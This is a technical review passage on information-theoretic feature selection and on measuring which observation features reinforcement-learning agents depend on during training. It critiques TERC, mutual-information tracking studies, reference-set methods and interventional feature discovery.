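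*A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral, 2023) uses the decomposition to define relevant and redundant features. *Directed Redundancy in Time Series* (2024) shows why positive scores alone are a poor guide to redundancy. In its example, four processes all have positive transfer entropy to a fifth, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that all four provide some common information.

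### Other ways to choose features

Many selection methods choose features in steps. Forward selection starts with no features and adds the most informative one at each step. On the balancing controller, each of the three features would score zero on its own, so forward selection would stop with an empty set. Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes the least useful one at each step. TERC's second algorithm is a one-pass form of backward elimination.

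*Causal Feature Selection via Transfer Entropy* (Bonetti, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) applies both procedures to time series, using transfer entropy to estimate the flow of information from the features to the target. The 2024 conference version gives guarantees on regression and classification errors for both exact values and finite samples, whereas TERC's theorems assume exact scores.

Westphal and colleagues argue that earlier importance measures handle duplicate features badly, because some keep both copies and others discard both. They also point out that correlation-based methods miss synergy between features and that gradient-guided searches may not find the best subset.

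*Sequential knockoffs for variable selection in reinforcement learning* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the environment instead of a trained policy. The goal is a small state that still has the Markov property, which means that once the present state is known, the past adds no information about the future. Each real feature is compared with a knockoff, an artificial version that keeps the feature's correlations with the other features but has no connection of its own to the outcome. This is a more demanding comparison than one with pure noise.

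### Deciding that a score is zero

In TERC, Westphal and colleagues estimate each feature's score as the difference between two mutual information values from MINE, so even an irrelevant feature rarely scores exactly 0. As a baseline, they add a random variable after training, which the agent never received, and estimate its score too. They keep a feature only if the bottom of its 95% interval over 10 runs is above the top of the random variable's interval. They assume the estimates are normally distributed, and credit Wollstadt and colleagues with a similar comparison.

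According to *Transfer entropy for finite data* (2025), the significance level for transfer entropy needs correction when an analyst makes many comparisons, and arguably should also depend on the length of the recording. TERC uses the same threshold whether there are 7 features or 50. Requiring that the intervals not overlap helps, because it is stricter than a 5% test. If the estimates are normal and equally variable, an irrelevant feature passes about 0.3% of the time. With 47 irrelevant features and independent comparisons, at least one would pass in about one in eight analyses.

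An agent trained with a random feature usually gives it some small weight, so the feature's true score is slightly above 0. A variable added after training has a true score of exactly 0. A long enough recording could reveal this difference, so "zero" here means too small for this estimator to detect in this recording.

### The experiments at a glance

The experiments compare TERC with two other methods. Permutation importance shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much worse a model's predictions become. Ultra Marginal Feature Importance (UMFI) tries to resolve redundancy, and the computation it needs, like TERC's, grows in proportion to the number of features. All three use the random-variable threshold.

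| Test | TERC | UMFI | Permutation importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic data, four matching features | smallest sufficient set | no features | no features |
| Synthetic data, two matching triplets | smallest sufficient set | no features | no features |
| Secret Key Game | all 3 secret keys | all 3 secret keys | 2 of the 3 |
| Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, Pendulum | all original features, no random ones | all original features, no random ones | missed some original features |
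| Tit-for-N-Tats | expected history length | wrong set | wrong set |

### Synthetic data

Both synthetic datasets have six binary features and 10,000 samples. In the first, X1, X2 and X3 are independent random bits, and the other three features are copies of X1. In the second, each of the three bits has one copy. The target is 1 when X1, X2 and X3 all agree and 0 otherwise, so three features are enough to determine it. TERC found a sufficient set of three features in both datasets.

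Westphal and colleagues call this target a three-way XOR, but the rule they describe is different. An XOR of three bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Under their rule, two known bits determine the target unless they are equal, so the exact scores of X2 and X3 in the first dataset are 0.5 bits each, not 1.

They attribute the failure of the other two methods to redundancy among more than two features. This can't be the full explanation for permutation importance, because X2 and X3 have no copies in the first dataset. Shuffling either one should have spoiled the predictions of any model that had learned the rule. The model may not have learned the rule, or the threshold may have been too high. In either case, the comparison makes permutation importance look weaker than it is.

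### The Secret Key Game

This game adapts a scheme by the cryptographer Adi Shamir for dividing a secret among several people. The secret is the point where a quadratic curve crosses the vertical axis. It takes exactly three points on the curve to determine the secret. In the game, the agent receives 25 or 50 random whole numbers from 0 to 10. Three of them, always in the same positions, are the heights of the curve at x = 1, 2 and 3. The agent guesses the secret and loses reward equal to the size of its error.

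Interpolation gives the secret as

$$y_0 = 3y_1 - 3y_2 + y_3.$$

For a perfect agent, a missing key leaves 11 equally likely answers, so each of the three keys has an exact score of log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. The scores are equal even though y₃ changes the answer only a third as much as the others. Permutation importance found only two keys, perhaps because shuffling y₃ changes the guesses least.

With 25 keys, Westphal and colleagues placed the secret keys at positions 2, 6 and 25. TERC and UMFI selected exactly these three, and the results with 50 keys were similar. New agents trained on the three selected keys earned the highest reward. The scores of the secret keys rose over the four quarters of training, as the agent learned to work out the secret.

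The game shows that TERC can find a few useful features among many useless ones, but the conditions are favourable. All the numbers are independent, so the algorithm has no redundancy to resolve. The agent's guesses also don't affect what it observes next, so the time steps are independent, unlike those in most recordings.

### Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Pendulum

The next tests use three standard simulations: Cart Pole; Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft on a target; and Pendulum, where it must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Westphal and colleagues added random variables to the observations (three in Cart Pole) and trained agents until their performance levelled off. They used an actor-critic method for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and PPO for Pendulum, with five runs per training result.

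TERC and UMFI removed the random variables and kept all the original variables. In Cart Pole, agents trained on the reduced set learned faster than agents that also received the random variables. The removals confirm that both methods reject pure noise, which is easier than rejecting a feature that correlates with useful ones but adds no information to them.

The plots of the scores during training are more informative about the policies:

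| Environment | Early in training | Middle of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart Pole | pole's angular velocity only | cart's position and velocity rise | pole's angle rises, the others fall |
| Lunar Lander | lander's angle | speed and position | contact between legs and ground |
| Pendulum | almost nothing | vertical position and angular velocity | horizontal position rises |

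Westphal and colleagues interpret these as phases of a strategy. The Cart Pole agent first balances the pole by moving in one direction until it reaches the edge, then learns to avoid the edge, and finally stays near the centre and makes small corrections to the pole's angle. The Pendulum agent learns to swing the pendulum up before it learns to hold it still.

These explanations are plausible, but the scores also depend on which states the agent visits. A feature's score can't exceed its entropy. If the lander's legs touch the ground in 1% of time steps, the contact feature can score at most 0.08 bits, compared with 0.72 bits if they touch it in 20%. Its score could therefore rise because the agent lands more often, with no change in how the network responds to contact. Likewise, if a cart stays near the centre, its position hardly varies, which limits the position feature's score.

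In Pendulum, the tip moves on a circle, so its vertical position determines its horizontal position except for whether it is left or right of the pivot. Either position can therefore add at most 1 bit of information once the other is known. Angular velocity has no such limit, so comparing its score with those of the positions understates how much the policy may rely on the positions.

Each quarter of training also pools data from many versions of the policy. Suppose an agent always pushes left in the first half of a quarter and always right in the second, regardless of its observations. Any feature that shifts halfway through will predict the action, and it can score a full bit if no other feature shifts with it. The random comparison variable can't reveal this problem because its distribution doesn't change over training.

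### History length against Tit-for-N-Tats

The final experiment tests how many past moves an agent needs to remember. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a higher reward in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A Tit-for-N-Tats opponent defects only after N defections in a row, so the best response is to defect N − 1 times, cooperate once and start again. An agent has to remember N − 1 rounds to do this.

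Westphal and colleagues trained tabular Q-learning agents, which store a value for every combination of history and move. The agents remembered up to nine rounds and faced opponents up to Tit-for-10-Tats. TERC selected the expected number of rounds, for example two for Tit-for-3-Tats, while UMFI and permutation importance did not. Agents with shorter histories settled on worse strategies. Two rounds were enough for optimal play against Tit-for-3-Tats, but optimal play against Tit-for-10-Tats required all nine.

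However, exactly optimal play violates the assumption behind the second algorithm. Against Tit-for-4-Tats, the agent repeats defect, defect, defect, cooperate. Either the last three moves or the single move from four rounds ago determines the next one, so one group has three members and the other has one. Westphal and colleagues nevertheless state that the assumption holds in all their experiments.

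The result then depends on the order of the search. With nine remembered rounds, a search that starts with the oldest keeps the latest three, while one that starts with the latest keeps only the round from eight moves ago. Occasional exploratory moves would break the cycle and make the older rounds less reliable predictors, which may be why the experiment gave the expected answer.

Both sets predict the recorded moves perfectly, but they aren't equally useful. An agent that remembers only the round from eight moves ago can continue an existing cycle, but it can't count its recent defections, so it can't learn to produce the cycle from an arbitrary start. A feature set can therefore contain all the information about a trained agent's actions and still not be enough to learn from.

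### From final performance to the policy

The preprint's abstract claimed that the algorithm provably excludes variables with no effect on the agent's final performance, and that this makes learning more sample efficient. The work appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *TERC* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026). The revised abstract, as the summary site Wizwand reproduces it, refers instead to variables that do not affect the agent's policy during learning, and places the efficiency gains "at retraining and inference time on the reduced state".

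The revised wording fits the method better because TERC is based on the agent's actions, not its reward. A feature can affect the actions without affecting the reward, as the example of the vehicle that follows road signs shows. At the first junction, the sign determines which way the vehicle turns, but both roads are equally good, so TERC would keep a feature that has no effect on the outcome there.

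The opposite error, dropping a useful feature, can do more damage. Suppose an agent settles on following walls and never learns to use its map. The map scores 0 and the algorithm drops it. A new agent trained without the map can still match the old one's performance, but it can never learn the better strategy that the map would have allowed.

The change also makes clear that someone has to train the first agent on every feature before TERC can measure anything, so the method saves effort only if the designer trains further agents or runs the smaller one for long enough. The revised abstract reports that inference, the computation of an action from an observation, becomes up to 2.6 times faster. Wizwand's list of results gives this figure for the Secret Key Game with 50 keys, where 47 of the inputs are useless by design. The speedup is 1.47 times with 25 keys, 1.25 in Lunar Lander and 1.05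 in Pendulum. The lower figures are a more realistic guide for a controller whose designers have already chosen its sensors with some care.

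## Following the measures while an agent learns

TERC's plots divide training into quarters, and each quarter mixes many versions of the policy. Measuring a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the policy saved at single points in training, avoids this mixing. The measured values can still change for reasons other than the policy, such as the amount of data or the situations the agent has learned to reach.

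### Two earlier curves

Pei and Hou (2019), in *Learning Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, tracked how much a game-playing network's representation Z reveals about the screen image X. They trained agents on Atari games with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and estimated I(X;Z) with MINE every 2,000 updates. Each time, they drew 64 pairs of image and representation, reinitialized the estimator and trained it for 256 steps. In Pong, the estimate rose and then fell. They interpret this as the network first taking in information about the screen and then discarding what it doesn't need.

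The curve for another game, Qbert, fluctuated more. Pei and Hou attribute this to better policies reaching new screens, which the network then has to encode. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent trained with a penalty on I(X;Z) suddenly lost much of this information at about the time its reward began to fall.

Sixty-four pairs are very few for MINE, and Pei and Hou trained and evaluated the estimator on the same pairs, so memorisation could inflate any point on the curve. A fall in the curve is also hard to interpret. A network without added noise gives each image a single code, so the true I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the images as long as different images get different codes. A lower estimate may then only mean that the codes became harder for MINE to tell apart. Even a perfect estimate would measure all the information the network keeps about the screen, whether or not the agent's actions depend on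 it.

Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, measured how much an agent depends on its own memory. The agent had to reproduce the repeating pattern 2, 1, 1. With probability h, a whole repetition was invisible, and the agent had to continue from memory. They trained 30 agents for each of 11 values of h. They paused training every 100 steps and recorded 600 time steps from the frozen agent, so each measurement describes a single policy.

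The measure of autonomy is I(S′;S|E), where S is the present memory state, S′ is the next one and E is the state of the environment. It measures how much knowing S helps an observer predict S′ when the observer already knows E. In one run with h = 0.9, about two-thirds of the agent's choices were correct at first, a rate it could achieve by always choosing 1. As its success rate approached 100%, the redundancy between memory and environment also rose.

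At the end of training, autonomy was a small part of the total information I(S′;S,E) when h was 0.5 or less, and most of it when h was higher. Autonomy in bits sometimes fell as h rose because the total was shrinking, so only its share of the total showed the growing reliance on memory.

Ingel and colleagues then checked this interpretation by showing the agents a wrong symbol one time in five. When h was high, the agents coped better at the points in training where their memory supplied more unique information. A second test, which replaced the pattern with 2, 2, 2, was less informative. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and continued the old one when they couldn't.

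The estimates in bits are uncertain. Ingel and colleagues sorted the memory into 15 bins, and the environment has six states. If the memory used every bin in every state, the counting bias for 600 steps would be about 1.4 bits. A trained memory probably uses far fewer bins, but that number can change during training, and the bias would change with it.

### A robot arm that learns to reach

Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025), in *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the actions directly. They used PPO to train a simulated robot arm to reach random targets for 200,000 steps. They divided the state, the three-dimensional distance to the target, into 1,000 bins, and the movement command into 343. Then they counted how often each combination occurred. With S′ for the next state, the results in bits were:

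| Quantity | First 5,000 steps | Peak | All 200,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H(S) | 3.39 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| H(A) | 8.37 | 8.40 | 6.68 |
| I(S;A) | 0.84 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| I(A;S′) | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| I(S,A;S′) | 3.15 | 3.46 | 1.93 |

Over the same period, the average attempt shortened from about 450 steps to about 4. Reid and colleagues conclude that the agent became more selective in what it responded to. They attribute the rise in I(S,A;S′) to the agent learning how its movements change the state, and the later fall to the agent settling on a few efficient movements.

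The rise in I(S;A) is probably real, because an arm can't reach random targets in four steps without responding to where they are. Its size and timing are less certain. Reid and colleagues trained the agent four times, changing only the random seed. They describe the results as qualitatively identical but report figures for only one seed and no statistics across the four.

The windows are also cumulative, so each point includes every step since the start of training. Suppose an agent ignores a fair binary sensor for the first half of training and copies it for the second half. Over the whole recording, its actions match the sensor 75% of the time, and the cumulative figure is 0.19 bits, although its actions under the current policy reveal 1 bit. If the agent instead copied the sensor in the first half and did the opposite in the second, the cumulative figure would be 0 bits, even though its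 actions would reveal 1 bit under each policy.

The arm's performance levelled off after about 75,000 steps, while the cumulative I(S;A) rose from about 2.5 bits to 2.83. This rise could mean that the policy was still changing, or it could have happened only because the early data became a smaller part of the total. A sliding window, which covers only a fixed number of recent steps, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

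The paper's introduction gives I(S;A)/H(S) as rising from 29.8% to 37.3%, but its discussion gives 24.7% to 63.8%, which the table supports. Reid and colleagues interpret the 63.8% to mean that the agent can infer almost two-thirds of its action from the state, but dividing by H(S) gives the share of the *state's* uncertainty that the action removes. The share of the action's uncertainty that the state explains is I(S;A)/H(A), which rose from 10% to 42%.

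The state is also described both as the distance to the target and as the arm's position in a grid. The right movement depends on where the target is relative to the arm, so the arm's position alone would carry much less information about which movement is right.

### Counting error in the robot-arm figures

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how much the counting bias might matter. The arm used few of the 1,000 state bins regularly. An entropy of 3.39 bits corresponds to 2^3.39, or about 10, equally common states, and 4.44 bits corresponds to about 22. With these as the numbers of states and 343 actions, the bias formula gives

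$$\frac{(10.4-1)\times 342}{2\times 5{,}000\times 0.693}\approx 0.5\ \text{bits}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{(21.7-1)\times 342}{2\times 200{,}000\times 0.693}\approx 0.03\ \text{bits}$$

for the first 5,000 steps and the whole run. More than half of the initial 0.84 bits could therefore be counting error, but almost none of the final 2.83. The early error could be even larger, because 2^H(S) gives little weight to rare states, and rare states add to the bias.

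Correcting for the bias would make the rise in I(S;A) larger, from about 0.4 bits to 2.8, and the 238% growth reported in the abstract would become more than 600%. The percentage isn't very informative because it depends so heavily on the starting value, which is the least reliable one.

The same error casts doubt on the rise and fall of I(S,A;S′). In the first window, the joint entropy H(S,A) is 10.9 bits, equivalent to about 1,900 equally common combinations of state and action. With 5,000 steps, each combination would occur fewer than three times on average. A combination that occurs only once appears to predict its next state perfectly, so the initial estimate of 3.15 bits, or 93% of H(S′), is almost certainly too high. More data would lower this estimate even if the policy never changed. Reid and colleagues may still be right that the arm settled on fewer movements, but this curve is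 weak evidence for it. They also place the curve's peak at around 80,000 steps in one passage and around 20,000 in another.

### Noise in the sensors and the motors

For their second experiment, Reid and colleagues froze the trained policy and ran it for 20,000 steps. Halfway through, they began to add random noise with a variance of 0.1, either to the observations, to imitate a faulty sensor, or to the actions, to imitate a faulty motor. They used sliding windows of 2,000 steps. The changes in bits were:

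| Quantity | Noise in the actions | Noise in the observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H(S) | −0.034 | −0.093 |
| H(A) | −0.049 | −0.218 |
| I(S;A) | +0.003 | −0.058 |
| I(A;S′) | −0.177 | −0.668 |
| I(S,A;S′) | −0.119 | −0.589 |
| I(S;S′) | −0.80 | −1.83 |

According to the abstract, sensor noise causes "pronounced drops in state-action coupling", while motor noise leaves it intact. The table shows a drop of 0.058 bits in I(S;A), about 2% of its value at the end of training. This change is hard to distinguish from counting error. The arm used about 27 state bins, and the number of different actions fell from about 150 to 61 in both tests. For 2,000 steps, the bias formula gives a bias of about 1.4 bits before the noise and 0.6 bits after it. Neither estimate is reliable with so few steps per state-action combination, but errors of that size could hide a real change many times larger than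 0.058 bits.

The larger changes are more convincing evidence of a fault, but they don't clearly show which kind. Both kinds of noise lowered the last three measures, and sensor noise lowered them more. When Reid and colleagues raised the variance of the motor noise to 1.0, its effect on I(S;S′) grew from 0.80 bits to 1.32. A severe motor fault might therefore look like a mild sensor fault. They also present the measures as an early warning of declining performance, but they report no rewards for the noise tests, so readers can't tell whether the measures or the rewards would have fallen first.

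*A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), a later paper from the same company, Semarx Research, tests more agents, using 21 frozen policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its detection rates exclude agents with unstable baselines, because setting an alarm threshold requires a stable baseline, but an operator would still have to monitor those agents.

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, report that a measure of how well the agent and its environment predict each other detected 89.3% of faults, while monitoring the reward detected 44.0%. Both papers treat the interaction as a whole, so an alarm wouldn't identify which observation features' influence on the actions had changed.

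### A changed policy or changed visits

As with the balancing controller, agents that follow the same rule can give very different figures in different situations. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a "majority tit-for-tat" player whose move is a fixed function of a public signal from the other players. Although only the signal differed between runs, I(observation; action) for this player ranged from 0.004 to 1.000 bits, with an average of 0.880.

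Ingel and colleagues saw the same effect in a second experiment, where an agent collected food in a small grid. They computed the measures twice for the same series of policies, once with fixed starting positions and once with random ones. The two sets of measurements differed considerably in the first half of training.

The effect can even reverse a trend. Suppose a vehicle has an obstacle sensor and should brake only when the sensor shows an obstacle. Early in training, there is an obstacle in half of all steps, and the vehicle makes the right choice 80% of the time. Later it steers around most obstacles, so there is one in only 5% of steps, and it makes the right choice 95% of the time. The braking decision then carries this much information about the sensor, in bits:

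| Policy | Early situations (obstacle in 50%) | Late situations (obstacle in 5%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early (80% right) | 0.278 | 0.056 |
| Late (95% right) | 0.714 | 0.167 |

Recordings of the vehicle at the two stages would give 0.278 and 0.167 bits. The fall comes entirely from the change in situations, since the late policy has the higher value in both columns. Without that comparison, the fall could be mistaken for a declining dependence on the sensor.

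A *fixed reference set* of observations separates the two causes. The analyst stores one collection of observations, feeds it to every checkpoint and reads off the action probabilities. The checkpoints only answer and never act, so they can't change what comes next. If d₁ and d₂ are the early and late situations, and π₁ and π₂ are the early and late policies, the total change splits into

$$I_{d_2}(\pi_2)-I_{d_1}(\pi_1)=\underbrace{I_{d_1}(\pi_2)-I_{d_1}(\pi_1)}_{\text{policy}}+\underbrace{I_{d_2}(\pi_2)-I_{d_1}(\pi_2)}_{\text{situations}}.$$

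For the vehicle, this is +0.44 − 0.55 = −0.11 bits. With the late situations as the reference, the split is +0.11 for the policy and −0.22 for the situations. The signs are the same, but the sizes depend on the reference set, so the analyst has to report where the observations came from.

Taking equal numbers of observations from every checkpoint is a reasonable compromise. Observations from the finished agent alone would test the early policies mostly on situations absent from their training, where the network's response is an incidental result of training. For a policy with memory, the analyst has to store whole sequences, because the action also depends on earlier observations.

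The problem also affects Shapley values. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* fills in unknown features from the states that the policy visits, so the replacement values change from one checkpoint to the next unless the analyst holds them fixed.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses fixed cases to study a language model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. It takes instructions that an early checkpoint failed to follow and tracks how much each segment of the prompt contributes to the error at later checkpoints. Training on example answers shifted these contributions most, and the final reinforcement learning stage shifted them less. However, some cases selected because one checkpoint got them wrong will be near misses, for which almost any later change in the model will look like a correction.

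### Individual features and groups over training

Other recent papers follow features through training without measuring information. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) plots SHAP values, which approximate Shapley values for single decisions, over 50 episodes of pole balancing. Feature 0, which the paper labels as the pole's angle, becomes dominant. This agrees with the late rise of the pole's angle in TERC's Cart Pole plot, but the label needs checking because feature 0 is the cart's position in the widely used Gym version of the task.

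*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) compares SHAP rankings for a controller of industrial air compressors. After five training iterations, the level of one compressor ranked highest. In the well-trained agent, the air pressure and the first forecast feature ranked highest. The paper calls the early ranking incorrect and warns against interpreting it. An early ranking can still accurately describe a bad policy, and a curve over training needs these early measurements, but they don't show which sensors the task requires.

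*Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery* (2025) studies a whole group of sensors in a physical experiment, where agents were trained to raise or lower the drag on an object with or without measurements of the flow around it. Without the flow measurements, agents trained to raise drag barely improved. Agents trained to lower it learned well either way, though less consistently without the measurements. These results show when a sensor group helps learning, but not how much any one policy depends on it, because they compare agents trained on different inputs.

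Two other studies come close to tracking feature groups in bits. Lee and colleagues use masks only to make training harder, while Chittepu and colleagues measure success rather than bits, and only after the agent's memory program is complete. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine groups of observation features, masks scored in bits, and checkpoints over training.

### Rules as an alternative to bits

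*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) tracks features by extracting readable rules from the agent's behaviour. The software searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits recorded pairs of situation and action. One such rule is "go forward if you are carrying nothing and a shelf for delivery is at most one cell to the north". *Feature coverage* is the share of the rules' conditions that mention a given feature.

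In one experiment, two agents moved shelves around a simulated warehouse. During training, the coverage of the delivery location fell from 25% to 20%, while the coverage of shelves ready for delivery rose. Since the coverage figures for all features add up to 100%, the delivery location's figure could fall without the agents depending on the location any less. When measured in bits, each feature's figure can rise or fall independently.

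Coverage also ignores how often a rule applies. The balancing controller needs four rules, one for each combination of lean and switch position, and each rule has two conditions. The lean and the switch therefore have a coverage of 50% each, even if the switch is at "reversed" only one time in ten. This makes coverage less sensitive than mutual information to changes in the situations the agent encounters, provided that the recording includes every combination. But a search for the shortest rules leaves out a sensor that duplicates another, so coverage can't show redundancy.

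The more serious limitation is that the coverage figures describe rules that miss most of what the agents do. In the warehouse, the rules reproduced about 8% of actions at the start of training and almost 30% at the end. The rules for loading a shelf fitted better than those for moving, perhaps because several sequences of moves can lead to the same place.

Veronese and colleagues also tested the features with a kind of masking, in which they randomly changed values in the rules, such as "carrying a shelf for delivery" to "carrying another shelf", and measured how many actions the rules still reproduced. In the warehouse, the agent's own load and the shelves ready for delivery mattered most, which agrees with the coverage figures. The agreement was weaker in a second game, where two agents guard a landmark against an opponent. The position of the opposing side stood out in the coverage figures,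 but changing its value reduced the number of reproduced actions about as much as changing any other feature.

In the same game, the rules for moving up and down stopped matching the opponent's actions partway through training. Veronese and colleagues traced this to the situations, in which the landmarks were often almost level with each other and the opponent had largely stopped moving vertically. Their measure of *semantic distance* avoids this problem by comparing the actions that two sets of rules produce in the same fixed situations. By this measure, the rules kept changing after the reward had levelled off.

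### A procedure for tracking groups

The parts of a better study already exist. An analyst could combine them as follows:

1. Choose the feature groups before seeing any results, and keep all copies of the same information in one group.
2. Save the untrained network and a series of checkpoints, with more of them early on. Most of the robot arm's improvement came in the first 25,000 of 200,000 steps, and ten evenly spaced checkpoints would include only one from that period.
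3. Run every checkpoint with learning switched off, for the same number of steps, and record its observations and action probabilities.
4. Combine equal samples of these observations into a reference set, and record every checkpoint's action probabilities on it.
5. For each checkpoint, train one predictor of the action on all the features and another on all the features except one group. The difference in log loss on held-out episodes estimates I(A;G|R), the information that group G adds to the remaining features R.
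6. Shuffle the group's values, train the first predictor again and repeat the comparison. Any remaining information is estimation error.
7. Repeat everything with several seeds and plot each run separately.

Steps 3 and 4 give two curves for each group, one for the agent's own situations and one for the reference set. If only the first curve rises, the agent has probably started to visit situations where the group matters more. To find out which of two matching sensors the network uses, the analyst should also shuffle each one at the policy's input.

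The shuffling in step 6 has to stay within one checkpoint to avoid the problem with TERC's pooled quarters. Observations and actions can also drift together within an episode if, for example, the fuel runs down while the agent gradually slows for an unrelated reason. Shuffling removes this shared drift along with any real dependence, so the comparison counts the drift as information. Swapping the group's readings between whole episodes, step for step, preserves this kind of drift and makes the comparison fairer.

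Five groups and ten checkpoints give 50 comparisons per seed, so two or three would pass a 5% test by chance. One remedy is to find the largest score across all groups and checkpoints in each shuffled data set, and to accept only real scores that exceed nearly all of these maxima. A test at the 5% level needs at least 19 shuffles.

The seeds matter because checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent samples would. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* rejects the interpretation that the information values of learned policies form two distinct groups, although they seemed to with five seeds.

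All this takes a lot of computation. Five groups, ten checkpoints and ten seeds require 600 predictors for each set of observations, and 19 shuffles add another 9,500. The predictors can be small, and because they learn from recordings, the agent doesn't need further training. An analyst without enough computing power to train them all could shuffle at only a few checkpoints, but cutting the number of seeds would make it hard to tell a general pattern of learning from the history of one agent.

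## What the measurements explain about a control policy

Estimates of I(A;G|R) can help an engineer decide which sensors to leave out of a new agent, find out when an agent began to depend on a sensor, and choose which input to inspect after a failure. On their own, the estimates don't show that a feature helps the agent earn reward, and certain conditions must hold for them to show that it influences the actions.

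### Dropping sensors, dating changes and tracing faults

A feature group that adds about 0 bits is a good candidate for removal from the next agent, but not from the current one, whose network may depend on it. The designer still has to train the new agent without the group and check its reward.

Comparing training checkpoints can show when a policy began to depend on a group of features. Suppose the estimate of how much the actions reveal about the group, measured on a fixed reference set, is no higher than the estimation error at 20,000 steps and well above it at 30,000, and the same happens with other seeds. If nothing outside the group carries the same information, the policy began to depend on the group between those two checkpoints. The measurements don't explain why the change happened then.

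Failures are easier to trace in a deployed controller because its weights are usually fixed. An engineer can feed the logged observations into a stored copy of the policy and compare its commands with the logged ones. If they differ by more than the policy's randomness, the fault lies after the network. If they agree, either the inputs have changed or the same commands no longer have the same effect. The engineer can then replace one group of inputs at a time with readings from a similar moment before the failure, and see which replacement restores the usual command. A drop in mutual information is a weaker clue, because sensor noise and motor noise lowered many of the same figures in the robot arm's noise tests.

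### Wording a finding

Suppose a walking robot has 20 observation features, two of which report whether each foot touches the ground. An analyst finds that this pair adds 0.30 bits to the other 18 features, compared with 0.02 bits for shuffled data. It is tempting to write that the robot uses its foot sensors to keep its balance. The measurement supports a narrower sentence:

In 50 held-out episodes of walking on flat ground, the two foot-contact readings reduced uncertainty about the hip command (sorted into eight levels) by 0.30 bits when the other 18 features were already known. Shuffled foot-contact readings reduced it by 0.02 bits.

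The sentence specifies the ground because the figure could be different on a slope, and the eight levels because finer ones could give more bits. It leaves out balance because nobody has measured whether the robot falls. If shuffling the pair of contact readings at the network's input raised the number of falls from 1 to 14 in 50 episodes, the analyst could add that this robot falls more often when its contact readings are wrong. That test wouldn't show whether a robot trained without the sensors would fall.

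### Which way the influence runs

Mutual information is symmetric, so it would be the same whether the foot sensors influenced the hip command or responded to it. But the agent receives its observation before it acts, so an action can't have affected the reading from the same step.

Earlier actions can affect a feature's current value, as with the accelerometer on the timer-driven cart. A hidden cause can also affect both the feature and the action. For example, dips in the power supply might weaken a motor and disturb a gauge that the controller ignores. The gauge reading would then predict the motor's torque, and might even change first, although neither affects the other.

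A policy allows a firmer conclusion than most systems do, because the analyst knows everything that goes into it. If the network ignores feature X, its action probabilities depend only on the other inputs Z:

$$\pi(a|x,z)=\pi(a|z)\quad\Rightarrow\quad I(A;X|Z)=0.$$

A true value above 0 therefore means that the network's output depends on X in at least some of the recorded situations. This holds only if Z includes every other input and the policy's memory. The recording must also come from a single version of the policy and contain the network's commands rather than the motor's movements, and the policy's random choices must be independent of X. The cart example fails the memory condition because Z leaves out the timer. Once Z includes it, the accelerometer adds 0 bits.

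The converse doesn't hold, because a network can be wired to a sensor that another sensor duplicates.

### Which observations an agent controls

Influence in the other direction, from actions to observations, is harder to establish from recordings. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) test for it by experiment in *Discovering What You Can Control*. They change the agent's actions and look for observation features whose future values change as a result, a method they call *interventional boundary discovery*.

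The method runs the environment 80 times with a simple, wave-like pattern of actions and 80 times with random actions, for 200 steps each. For every run and feature, it computes the average change over 1, 5 and 10 steps. It then tests whether these averages differ between the two sets of runs and keeps the features whose difference is still significant after correcting for the number of tests. Random actions can't share a cause with anything else in the environment, so the average change in a feature the agent doesn't control should be the same in both sets.

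Liu and colleagues also show how passive mutual information can be misleading. In their construction, a hidden variable drives both the action and a distractor, a feature that the action doesn't affect. Suppose the hidden variable has a standard deviation of 1, and the action and the distractor each add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Another feature, which the agent does control, equals the action plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The distractor then shares 2.83 bits with the action, while the controlled feature shares only 0.50.

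In the main experiments, they added 6, 50 or 100 distractors to simulated control tasks and trained agents on the features that each method selected. Some distractors imitated the scale and rhythm of real features, and others drifted with progress through the episode. On reacher_hard, an arm-reaching task with six real features, the average returns with 50 distractors were:

| Method of choosing features | Return |
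| --- | --- |
| Keep all 56 | 12 |
| Mutual information with the actions | 12 |
| Information the action adds about the next value, given the current state | 7 |
| Gradients of a learned model of the environment | 5 |
| Value for recovering the action from two observations | 28 |
| Interventional boundary discovery | 929 |
| The six real features | 925 |

The passive methods did badly even though Liu and colleagues specified how many features to keep. But the gradient method used gradients of a model of the environment rather than of a policy, so its return of 5 is not evidence against saliency maps.

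The paper reports that the method matched the return from the real features in 11 of 12 settings. In one of these, a hopping task, both returns were 6, so the match means little. Selecting features wasn't always necessary. On a walking task with 50 distractors, agents that kept every feature had a return of 902, compared with 792 for the method.

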